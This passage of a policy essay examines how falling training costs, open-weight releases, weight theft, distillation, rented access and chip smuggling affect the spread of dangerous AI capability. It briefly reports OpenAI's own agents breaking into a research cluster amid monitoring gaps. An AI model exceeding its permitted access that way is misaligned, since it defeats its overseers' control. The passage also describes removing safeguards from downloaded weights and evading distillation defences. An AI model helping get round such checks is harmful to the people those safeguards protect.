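The true lag is probably longer than most of these figures. *How far behind are open models?* finds that open models trail by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones, and that both gaps have widened since January 2025. The gap is probably smaller on public tests because developers of open-weight models prepare more heavily for them, although technical faults at the companies that run these models for testers may exaggerate the difference. Closed companies also keep some of their best models unreleased, which hides part of their lead.

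Even ten months is shorter than any of the times the table gives for a $10 million budget. One reason is that developers of open-weight models, such as Z.ai, usually have far more than $10 million. A comparison between two models suggests that the leaders' spending may also be a poor guide to the minimum cost of a capability.

Moonshot, a Chinese company, released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, less than seven months after Grok 4. Epoch AI gives the two models almost the same capability score, 148 for Kimi and 147 for Grok, but estimates that Kimi took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about one eighty-sixth as much as Grok 4. At the price and chip speed behind the $700 million figure, that much computation would cost roughly $8 million. Even a sixtyfold yearly improvement would have cut the cost only about tenfold between the two releases.

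Much of the difference probably comes from Grok 4, which performed no better than some smaller models. GPT-5, released a month later, scored 150 with an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, only eleven times as much as Kimi. Epoch AI labels the compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, and the scores of all three models are uncertain by several points. Kimi may also do better on public tests than in real use. Still, the comparison suggests that a developer who uses compute carefully can sometimes match a leading model that used it wastefully, much sooner than the formula predicts.

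The $8 million leaves out the cost of Moonshot's research, and the company already had skilled staff and a series of earlier models. Someone else with $8 million could not necessarily have built Kimi.

### Good enough or better than everyone else

Some harms become possible at a fixed level of capability. For example, a model that can guide Amodei's loner through making a pathogen remains dangerous even if other people have better models, unless they can use those models to stop him. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very good protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. The access effect determines how long such a capability stays out of reach, so limits on compute can only delay its spread.

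Governments that rely on compute thresholds for oversight would have to keep lowering them as training becomes more efficient, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), which cites estimates of algorithmic progress from threefold to sixtyfold a year. It adds that the approach would probably fail if one consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Using a single H100, which is faster than a consumer chip, for a hundred days costs $4,800 at $2 an hour. The cost of a $700 million run would fall to that level in about eleven years at the threefold rate, five at tenfold and three at sixtyfold. These are long extrapolations, and MIRI's rate is based on less than three years of models.

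Other harms require an advantage over everyone else. A company that trades shares by computer profits from its speed only if it is at least slightly faster than its rivals. Seizing power is similar. The individual in the earlier example has Capability X after five years, but his opponents have 10,000 times his compute. For this kind of harm, compute remains a barrier to outsiders as long as the leaders stay well ahead. It gives no protection against a leader seizing power, which is what Davidson and his co-authors fear.

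People can draw opposite conclusions from the same figures. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives GLM-5.2 a score of 51 on one index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, while the best closed model at the time scored 60. If a model scoring 51 were enough to cause a catastrophe, keeping models closed would have protected the world for less than four months. If the attacker needed the best model, GLM-5.2 would not have been enough.

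The loss of control that Yudkowsky and Soares fear also begins at a fixed level of capability. Even if the leading developers stopped short of that level, falling costs would eventually let smaller developers reach it, as Pilz and colleagues warn.

Cyberattacks can belong to either category, depending on how quickly the defenders act. A company with a better model can find and fix a weakness before attackers discover it, but its customers remain exposed until they install the fix. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment from October 2026 in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The developers had published the fixes but hadn't yet sent them to users. An attacker in that position only needs a model good enough to exploit the weakness before the update arrives, even if the defenders have a better one.

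## Obtaining a capable model without training one

A malicious actor doesn't have to wait for training to get cheaper if he can use a model someone else has trained. He can download a published model, steal one, rent access to one, or train a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers. Only the last of these still takes much training compute.

### Downloading a published model

The strongest open-weight models come from China and are close to the best closed ones on public tests. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. Rogin and Frankel's *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* reports that it scored 57 on an index of about a dozen tests, three points behind the best closed American model. According to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, K3 was the first Chinese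 model to top a major coding leaderboard ahead of both Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models. Such scores probably overstate the ability of open models, which do worse on private tests. But the Firefox experiment with GLM-5.3 suggests that their hacking ability is real.

The hardware needed to run a model depends on the model's size. Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* describes more than thirty laptops, due in autumn 2026, with enough memory for a model of about 120 billion parameters. K3 is 23 times that size and needs several servers. Someone without servers can pay a company that hosts open models. Townhall's *America Won't Win the AI Race by Closing Itself Off* (2026) cites Georgia Tech research that found this costs about $0.23 per million tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads and writes), compared with $1.86 for closed models.

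A developer that has published its model's weights can't see what people do with their copies, close their accounts or add safeguards later. Anyone who has the weights can also cheaply remove the existing safeguards and train the model further for their own purposes. The American company Anysphere did this further training legitimately when it built a coding model on Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5. A developer therefore has to judge, before publishing the weights, how dangerous its model could become if a malicious actor modified it.

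*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes a test OpenAI ran before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. OpenAI trained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as a skilled attacker might. The resulting model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its own "High" level of danger. In biology, it did slightly better than existing open-weight models. OpenAI treated these findings as reasons to release the models.

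Comparing a new model with those already available could let each developer go slightly further than the last, so a series of releases can end with a dangerous model even though no single step looked large. The test also covered only what OpenAI's researchers could achieve in 2025, and attackers with better methods may later get more out of the same weights. Another company could skip the test altogether, since developers decide whether to release their models, as Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* points out.

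### Whether governments can limit release

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreigner could use its newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). It restored Fable 5 on 1 July with more safeguards. The letter worked because customers had only reached the models through Anthropic. According to Lawfare, Z.ai published GLM-5.2 the day after the order, and a similar letter could not have cut off access to that model.

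Cheung and Wang (2026) argue in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that the United States has no legal tool for regulating published weights. A January 2025 US export rule covered the weights of some closed models but exempted published ones, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*. The former official Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Trump administration doesn't enforce that rule. A new law might conflict with the First Amendment, because it is unclear whether weights count as speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends that any licensing scheme include protections for speech however the courts rule. Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risk, but only if governments apply them at the right points.

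China has more power over the strongest open-weight models because its own companies make them. In July 2026, its Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss options for restricting foreign access to their best models, including a ban on public release, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026). On 16 October, the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, CNAS sees the proposal as a possible turn away from China's long support for open models.

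The draft has three technical tests for a model: 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, two trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten. The compute figure is the same as in the revoked American order. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about 6 per cent of that, so an efficient model could stay well below the compute threshold and still be among the best. Press accounts differ on the role of "important data", meaning data that could endanger national security if leaked. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the size and ranking tests apply only to models trained on such data, while *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists it as a separate reason for control.

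The ministry's stated reason is similar to Bengio's and Amodei's fear. Its spokesperson warned that "non-state actors or malicious entities" could acquire AI that writes and modifies malicious code, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. But the draft exempts technology that is already public and offers automatic licences for open-source development. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters already have to register while the government considers comments, and that it is unclear what counts as exporting a model. So the rules might delay some future releases without stopping them, and K3 will remain available whatever the government decides.

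Most large American technology companies oppose new limits. Microsoft's letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), defends open models. More than 20 companies signed it at first, and the number of signatories later grew to nearly 150. Supporters argue that open models also help defenders. When Hugging Face's security staff tried to use a closed model to analyse more than 17,000 events from the attack on its servers, the model's safeguards blocked the work. According to Townhall, the staff used an open model instead and reconstructed the attack within hours.

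Anthropic didn't sign the letter. Amodei also rejects a ban, but he wants mandatory safety tests, controls on chips and action against distillation. Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* notes that these measures would favour companies that already own the compute, and that many signatories also stand to gain. Nvidia, for example, sells more chips if thousands of small developers need them. Anthropic (2026) has also argued that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army. Rules on publication would not affect such a model, which is close to Ngo's point about hostile states.

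Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* says that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but that this doesn't exempt them from the duty to reduce risks. For malicious use this seems right, because testing a model is useful only before it is published. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes making a model's openness depend on how safe it has proved to be. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* would have American companies publish capable models on a schedule, once each had passed an independent evaluation.

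However, a malicious person can download whichever model suits him, from any country. Strict tests in the United States would do little if a Chinese company published an equally capable model without them, and the same goes for strict tests in China if an American company did so. Publication is another case of the problem Hendrycks and colleagues describe, in which the least cautious group decides for everyone.

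### Stealing the weights

A thief who copies a closed model's weights gets its full capabilities without paying to train it. The thief can also run the model privately, so the owner can't cut off access by closing an account. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND, sorts possible thieves into five classes by the resources they could put into one operation. It also describes five levels of security, each of which should probably stop the corresponding class.

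| RAND's class of attacker | People | Time | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | 1 | Several days | $1,000 |
| Opportunistic professional | 1 | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| Crime syndicate or insider | 10 | Several months | $1 million |
| Leading state agency, ordinary operation | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| Most capable states, top-priority operation | 1,000 | Several years | $1 billion |

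An ordinary state operation in this table costs about a seventieth of the $700 million spent on Grok 4's final training run. A government with good spies could therefore save a lot of money by stealing a model instead of training one. RAND concluded that companies could not yet protect model weights from the most capable states, and that protecting them would take much more investment and probably the help of national security agencies.

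Companies don't claim to have solved the problem of stolen weights. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said the new measures should stop most criminals and other non-state attackers, but did not claim they would stop the most sophisticated attackers. One measure limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If the limit were 10 megabits a second, a thief would need about four weeks to copy a model the size of K3, which takes up about three terabytes. That gives security staff time to notice the theft.

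Since then, OpenAI's own agents have broken into one of its research clusters during the Hugging Face incident, and IANS found gaps in how the company monitored them. Both findings suggest that defences inside a leading company can be weaker than its managers believe, though neither shows that an outsider could have taken the weights. Companies publish few details of their security, partly because the details would help thieves, so outsiders can't easily check how strong it is.

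The known leaks have involved weights that a developer had already shared. In 2023 Meta gave researchers access to its first Llama model, and within about a week someone posted it online. In early 2024 Mistral, a French developer, said an employee of one of its customers had leaked an old model. No theft of a current frontier model appears to have become public, though a government that had stolen one would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

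Stealing a model would help states most, because they have the best hackers and the chips to run it. A criminal group or a disaffected employee could cause wider harm by posting the model's weights online, since anyone could then download them.

### Training on another model's answers

Distillation is a common, legitimate technique that developers use to make small, cheap versions of their own models. It also lets a company learn from a competitor's model without access to its weights. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic made further accusations in September, summarised in unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026).

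| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None given | Over 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | None given |
| Z.ai | None given | Over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | None given | Over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

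Moonshot apparently also sent some of its customers' questions to Claude and presented the replies as Kimi's. According to unwire.hk, it forwarded nearly 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 false accounts. Part of the increase since February may be due to better detection, but Anthropic's defences hadn't ended the practice.

The answers are cheap to buy. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, the total would be about 300 billion tokens, costing about $560,000 at the average closed-model price of $1.86 per million. Even at ten times that price, they would cost less than 1 per cent as much as Grok 4's final training run. The buyer still needs a model to train, the chips to train it and staff who know how to do so.

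In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations against six Chinese companies in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and say it makes development much faster and cheaper. They also call DeepSeek's well-known $5.6 million training cost misleading, because it leaves out the cost of the data obtained through distillation. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless.

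The advisory is stronger evidence that the copying happened than that it explains the Chinese models' success. It lists GPT-5 and Grok 4 among the sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3, but R1 first came out months before either of those models. The agencies must mean later versions of DeepSeek's models or have the dates wrong. They say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Fable had been available for less than three weeks in total before K3's release, so its answers probably affected only the last stages of K3's training. Neither the agencies nor Anthropic has shown how much worse the Chinese models would be without this data.

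Anthropic has a commercial interest in the dispute because these companies compete with it, and its critics have interests too. According to CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*, the signatories of the July letter distinguish distillation from theft and want the law to deal only with theft. OpenAI signed the letter, although it had earlier accused DeepSeek of violating OpenAI's terms by distilling its models.

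The accused are companies, not terrorist groups or criminal gangs. Copying on this scale takes thousands of accounts and a large training budget, so it mainly helps companies that could already train good models. Malicious people benefit if such a company then publishes the copied model. Anthropic argues that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, but someone who downloads the weights could remove them anyway. It matters more that distillation can bring a downloadable model closer in capability to the best models.

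### Renting access

Customers who rent a model need almost no compute of their own, but the provider can watch what they do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The customers included suspected government hackers, criminals and spyware companies. According to unwire.hk, a single operator could attack dozens of victims at once, and some break-ins took only two or three hours.

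Six cases involved software for conventional weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The group in Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers on three projects, including a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 kilometres. Anthropic's safeguards blocked some of the group's requests but missed others. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and Anthropic found no evidence that the group had produced a working weapon.

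Anthropic also describes five cases in which its models might have helped someone develop biological weapons. The customers were working scientists, and the company couldn't tell whether they meant any harm. One customer wanted help with a grant application for research at a military institute on making a virus more dangerous. A provider sees only what a customer types, and a scientist working on a vaccine may ask the same questions as one working on a weapon.

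Bans have limits too. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced each one the company closed. Some customers used stolen credentials, so the accounts belonged to innocent people. A ban also can't undo finished work. A consultant in Mali, who Anthropic believes had links to the state security service, used Claude to build a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards without the court orders the law requires. The system runs on models installed on site, so it kept working after Anthropic closed his account.

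Some evidence suggests that stricter checks on the best models help. All the misuse in the September report involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, except for one distillation case involving a more powerful model. That case was probably Z.ai's, because unwire.hk reports that the company first tried to copy Fable's hacking ability and switched to an older Opus model when Anthropic strengthened its defences. But people had also had less opportunity to misuse the newest models, which had been on sale for a much shorter time.

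Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and says they aren't typical, so the report can't show what share of misuse the company catches. Still, renting is the only one of the four routes that gives the model's owner a chance to notice an attack being prepared and warn the authorities.

### Small models for narrow purposes

Some harmful work doesn't need a frontier model. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a preprint by a RAND researcher, examined more than 5,000 open models and found that the size needed to reach a middling test score had fallen about tenfold in a year. It also estimated the computing power that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters would need to reproduce real cases of disinformation, email fraud, voice cloning and fake images. Ten Nvidia V100 chips, a model from 2017, were enough for every campaign. They would cost a few thousand dollars second-hand.

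Puri also measured the compute used in ordinary commercial and scientific work, such as predicting protein structures and training systems that recommend products. Each of these tasks took more compute than any of the harmful campaigns. A government therefore couldn't lower its compute thresholds enough to stop the campaigns without first restricting hospitals, universities and shops.

Puri's estimates assume that small models are good enough for fraud and disinformation, which he accepts nobody has fully proved. He cites some supporting evidence. In one study, models with as few as seven billion parameters were more politically persuasive than people, and in another, participants recognised fake faces only about 60 per cent of the time. But fraud and disinformation fall far short of catastrophe, and his research didn't cover biology.

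Biological models can be small as well. Training AlphaFold would take less than three days on one H100 and cost about $140. No limit on compute could prevent a run of that size. AlphaFold is not a weapon, though, and more ambitious models take far more compute. Training Evo 2, an open DNA model released in 2025, took more than 2,000 H100s. Its developers also left the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of its training data, to make the model less useful for designing such viruses.

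A general model can supply some of the scientific skill needed to use a specialised one, so a small biological model and a large general one might be more dangerous together than either is alone.

### The cost of running thousands of copies

Someone who has a model's weights still needs chips to run it, and a model as large as Kimi K3 needs many. The new laptops use 128 gigabytes of memory for about 120 billion parameters, or slightly more than one gigabyte per billion. At that rate, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up about three terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so K3 needs 38 H100s. Servers usually hold eight chips each, so K3 needs five servers, which hold 40 chips in total.

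At the October 2026 price of $2.74 per chip-hour, 40 chips cost about $110 an hour, or $960,000 a year. The wealth of the median American household would pay for 73 days. A company or a criminal group could easily afford this much computing power. Training Grok 4 would have needed 145,000 chips, more than 3,000 times as many.

One set of chips can run many copies of a model at once, because all the copies use the same weights. The number of copies depends on how much text each one keeps in memory and how fast it has to work. The table assumes 100 to 1,000 copies for each set of 40 chips, and 1.4 kilowatts per chip, as before.

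| Copies running at once | H100s | Rent per year | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40 to 400 | $1 million to $10 million | 0.06 to 0.6 MW |
| 10,000 | 400 to 4,000 | $10 million to $96 million | 0.6 to 6 MW |
| 50 million | 2 million to 20 million | $48 billion to $480 billion | 2,800 to 28,000 MW |

The last row is the size of Amodei's "country of geniuses". At the top of the range, it would take more than Stanford HAI's total for all the AI computing power in the world. At the bottom, it would need more power than any existing AI data centre has. Someone who stole or downloaded the weights of such a model could run only a tiny fraction of the copies that the leading companies could.

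The cost of running so many copies would hold back someone trying to seize power, but not Amodei's loner, who needs only one. Groups fall in between. Al-Qaeda's old budget of $30 million a year would pay to run roughly 3,000 to 30,000 copies of K3, if the group could find someone willing to rent it the chips.

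## Whether large amounts of computing power can be gathered unnoticed

A terrorist or criminal group almost certainly couldn't collect the roughly 145,000 chips needed to repeat Grok 4's training without being noticed, though a large state might. Smaller training runs are much easier to hide. A site that could repeat GPT-4's training in two months is close to the smallest that researchers can reliably find in satellite images, and some recent models needed less computing power than GPT-4.

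### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues argued in 2024 that governments could control AI more easily through compute than through data, algorithms or people, for four reasons. Compute is detectable, because a large training run takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. It is excludable, meaning that a chip's owner can stop others from using it. It is quantifiable, because anyone can count chips and look up their speed. Finally, only a few firms supply the best chips.

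The clearest difference between compute and algorithms is that it is easier to keep people from using compute. Two people can't use a chip's full capacity at once, but any number can use a published method. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

The supply of chips is still about as concentrated as it was in 2024, but the other three properties have held up less well. Smugglers have moved hundreds of thousands of chips past American export controls, so excluding a determined buyer is harder than it looked. Individual chips are still easy to measure, but nobody outside the industry knows where they all are. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a study for the Existential Risk Observatory, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them.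 They expect that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Outsiders can still detect the largest sites, but not always the smaller ones.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Washington think tank CNAS (2023) forecast that buyers linked to China could smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year if they tried. It thought the number should ideally stay in the tens or hundreds, well below what a single AI laboratory needs.

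The actual figure was probably much higher. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' stated stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS warns that this data is probably unreliable.

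Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers a longer period and estimates the total by the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's AI computing power. Public allegations account for nearly 300,000 of these, and the rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have found about a quarter of the diverted chips, but accepts that the true share could be from 10 to 80 per cent. It chose the one-quarter figure partly by comparison with tax evasion and corporate fraud, so the estimate of undetected smuggling is uncertain.

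The largest American prosecution began in March 2026, when prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert servers worth about $2.5 billion to China. Super Micro is not a defendant. One of the three, a contractor named Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty that October, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The indictment says that the scheme began around October 2023 and that Sun misled a US inspector about servers that had already gone to China.

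Epoch AI counts the Super Micro case as roughly 80,000 chips with the computing power of 141,000 H100s, almost exactly enough for a training run like Grok 4's. But the indictment explicitly alleges that only $510 million worth of servers reached China, and the two remaining defendants have not been convicted. The evidence is weaker in Epoch AI's next largest case, which involves Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has proved that the other 50,000 or so went to China.

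Other prosecutions involve smaller amounts. In November 2025 prosecutors accused four people of exporting hundreds of Nvidia chips through a Florida front company. In October 2026 the authorities arrested the owner of a Californian technology company over servers worth more than $300 million, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. Sentences can be light; in June 2026 one defendant received a year and a day in prison (Clough 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

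The US government spends little on catching smugglers. CNAS calculated that the likely profits from three reported smuggling cases, about $140 million, were more than double the responsible agency's annual spending on export enforcement. The think tank CSIS also believes that evasion is more common than people suspect. Its *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* recommends that the government certify chip distributors and approve the companies that ship the chips.

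### What the smuggling shows about malicious groups

If one organisation had collected all 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled, it could have done four training runs like Grok 4's at once. Even the low estimate would be enough for two. A state that can organise or tolerate smuggling on this scale can therefore get enough chips for a frontier model.

No single buyer is known to have had nearly that many. One vendor told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. One of the largest orders with a known buyer, worth $120 million, was 2,400 H100s for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. At the speed assumed earlier, those chips would take nearly 17 years to repeat Grok 4's training, but only eight months to repeat GPT-4's.

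The order was big enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia staff, according to Epoch AI. A group that wanted 145,000 chips would need sixty orders of that size. At the same price of $50,000 a chip, they would cost over $7 billion, not including a building to house them.

The known buyers were also ordinary businesses that wanted to develop or rent out AI. Selling restricted chips is legal within China, so although the smugglers had to deceive American officials, their customers could run the chips openly. A terrorist group would have to hide its chips for months from the government of whatever country it was in, while the chips used as much power as a town. The smuggling figures are therefore good evidence about what states and companies can get, but much weaker evidence about what outlaws can get.

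Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo argued that smuggled chips are of limited use because data centres are "massive and complex systems" and the company doesn't support or repair restricted products, Maruccia reports in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*. The lack of support is a handicap, but Chinese companies would hardly have kept buying the chips if it made them useless. The handicap would be more serious for a group with few engineers of its own.

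Some buyers can get computing power without smuggling chips. Epoch AI says US rules generally let Chinese customers rent chips located outside China, unless the customers are under sanctions or use the chips for a forbidden purpose. A CBS News investigation found that some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

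### Finding large sites from outside

Anyone with a few satellite images can learn a lot about a large data centre. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers distinguish one from a warehouse or a factory by its combination of cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. They then estimate the site's power from the number and size of the fans. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, this method gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Where Epoch AI had other estimates for comparison, its model's results were between 77 and 118 per cent of those estimates.

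The method can also produce wrong estimates. Epoch AI first estimated that a single building at Microsoft's site in Wisconsin used 1.5 gigawatts, which was far too high because the researchers had mistaken one type of cooler for another. They correct such errors with permits, company statements and sometimes drone footage. Local authorities in the United States publish many of these permits, but those in other countries often don't.

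Images can still reveal a good deal in a country with few public records. Epoch AI combined them with Huawei's statements and data on its chips to estimate that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia had 170 MW of computing equipment.

Epoch AI's catalogue covered only about 46 per cent of the world's AI computing power in December 2026 (range 30 to 79 per cent). Most of the rest probably belongs to well-known companies that aren't hiding it, since Epoch AI concentrates on large, recent sites and on the United States. It says it may miss sites below 100 MW. Intelligence agencies can probably find more, because they have better satellites, more staff and secret sources.

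Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect much smaller sites, down to about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100s. A site of that size normally needs industrial cooling equipment, which would look odd on such a small building. Smaller sites can use the same sort of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket.

Koopmanschap and Barten's main evidence is a test of a program that the researcher Joshua Clymer built to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 MW but missed all four of the smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four misses are not much evidence, and they acknowledge that their figure depends on this single analysis. A more thorough search might find smaller sites.

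The table combines their findings with the chip-hours given earlier for the two training runs. It uses their round figure of one kilowatt per chip instead of the 1.4 kilowatts used before.

| Site | Power | Can outsiders find it? | Time to repeat GPT-4's training | Time to repeat Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 100 MW | Yes, and it would be difficult to hide on purpose | 6 days | 5 months |
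| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | Usually, unless the owner hides it | 2 months | 4 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | Seldom | 19 months | 40 years |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | Hardly ever | 16 years | 400 years |

Deliberate concealment makes sites of every size harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they say little about how well concealment works and call this part of their study very uncertain. Sastry and colleagues noted in 2024 that an owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, but that nobody had yet demonstrated this with an AI supercomputer.

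### Electricity, suppliers and people

Power companies can see a large constant load that satellites might miss. A 10 MW data centre uses the same amount of electricity day and night, unlike most offices and shops. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do the same, and the US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency sites that could together draw more than 10,000 MW. Investigators can therefore use electricity records to list places to check, but they still have to visit them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with a commentary, suggests that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter to check that none has secretly become a data centre.

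Sales records are more promising because they work for sites of any size. So few factories make advanced chips that inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to the building where it ends up. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this tracking to keep working even if dangerous models come to need far fewer chips. But it wouldn't cover the millions of chips already sold, and no government tracks new ones this closely.

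Any of the many engineers, builders and suppliers who work on a frontier project could also reveal it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends programmes to protect whistleblowers, along with checks on suppliers' documents. A project with a few dozen committed members would leak less but would struggle to run 100,000 chips.

None of these methods reveals what an owner is doing with the chips. The location of Colossus 2 is public, but outsiders can't tell from a photograph whether its chips are being used to answer customers' queries or to train a model with a hidden loyalty. Sastry and colleagues point out that only the owner could report this, and that such reports raise privacy problems. A company leader or government that already has a data centre therefore only needs to hide what it is used for.

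### Smaller runs below the limit of detection

A malicious group may not need a training run as large as Grok 4's. By Epoch AI's estimates, Kimi K2.5 got almost the same score as Grok 4 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the speed assumed earlier, that is about four million chip-hours, or 1,700 H100s running for 100 days. A site with that many chips would draw about 2 MW, well below the 10 MW that Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably detect.

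Shipments of this size are common in chip smuggling. Eight of the twelve cases on Epoch AI's list involve more than 1,700 chips. The list includes only cases that were noticed, often years after the chips had gone. In a country without restrictions, buying or renting 1,700 chips is an ordinary business deal.

A group doing this in secret would still need skills like Moonshot's and tens of millions of dollars for the chips. That excludes individuals and most terrorist groups, but not a rich criminal group or a sanctioned state. Kimi may also be an exception. General estimates of algorithmic progress put the yearly fall in computing requirements at a factor of three to ten. The run that took 145,000 chips in 2025 would then need only 10,000 after about two and a half years at the slower rate, or a little over one year at the faster rate.

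Frontier training runs, by contrast, are growing, and if they continue at their recent pace, the largest could use around 2.5 million H100s by about 2027, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. An attempt to overtake the leading companies will therefore become harder to hide, although matching last year's models in secret will become easier.

### Training over scattered sites

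If many small sites could train one model together, each might be too small to notice. This is difficult because the chips have to communicate. In ordinary training, each group of chips works through different examples and calculates how the model's weights should change. The groups then have to combine their results before the next step, or they will end up with different models.

For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, a full set of changes to the weights is about two terabytes. Sending it over a connection of one gigabit a second, which is fast for an office, takes nearly four and a half hours. Sending a set after each of 50,000 training steps would take about 25 years. Inside a data centre, each chip's connection is typically hundreds of times faster and carries only part of the data.

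Researchers have reduced the problem by letting each site train alone for hundreds of steps before it shares its changes, and by compressing what it sends. If the sites shared their changes once every 500 steps, the 25 years would fall to about 18 days. But the sites' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so the model learns less from the same amount of computation.

Memory also limits how far training can be scattered, because with these methods every site usually has to hold the whole model. Training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, since the computer has to store more than the weights themselves. For a model with a trillion weights, each site would therefore usually need about 16 terabytes, the memory of 200 H100s.

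The largest public runs of this kind are small by frontier standards. In November 2024 the company Prime Intellect finished INTELLECT-1, a model with ten billion weights that contributors on three continents had trained on a trillion tokens. In March 2026 the Templar project announced Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so Covenant-72B needed about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. That is eight times as much as INTELLECT-1, but a thousandth as much as Grok 4 and a twelfth as much as Kimi K2.5.

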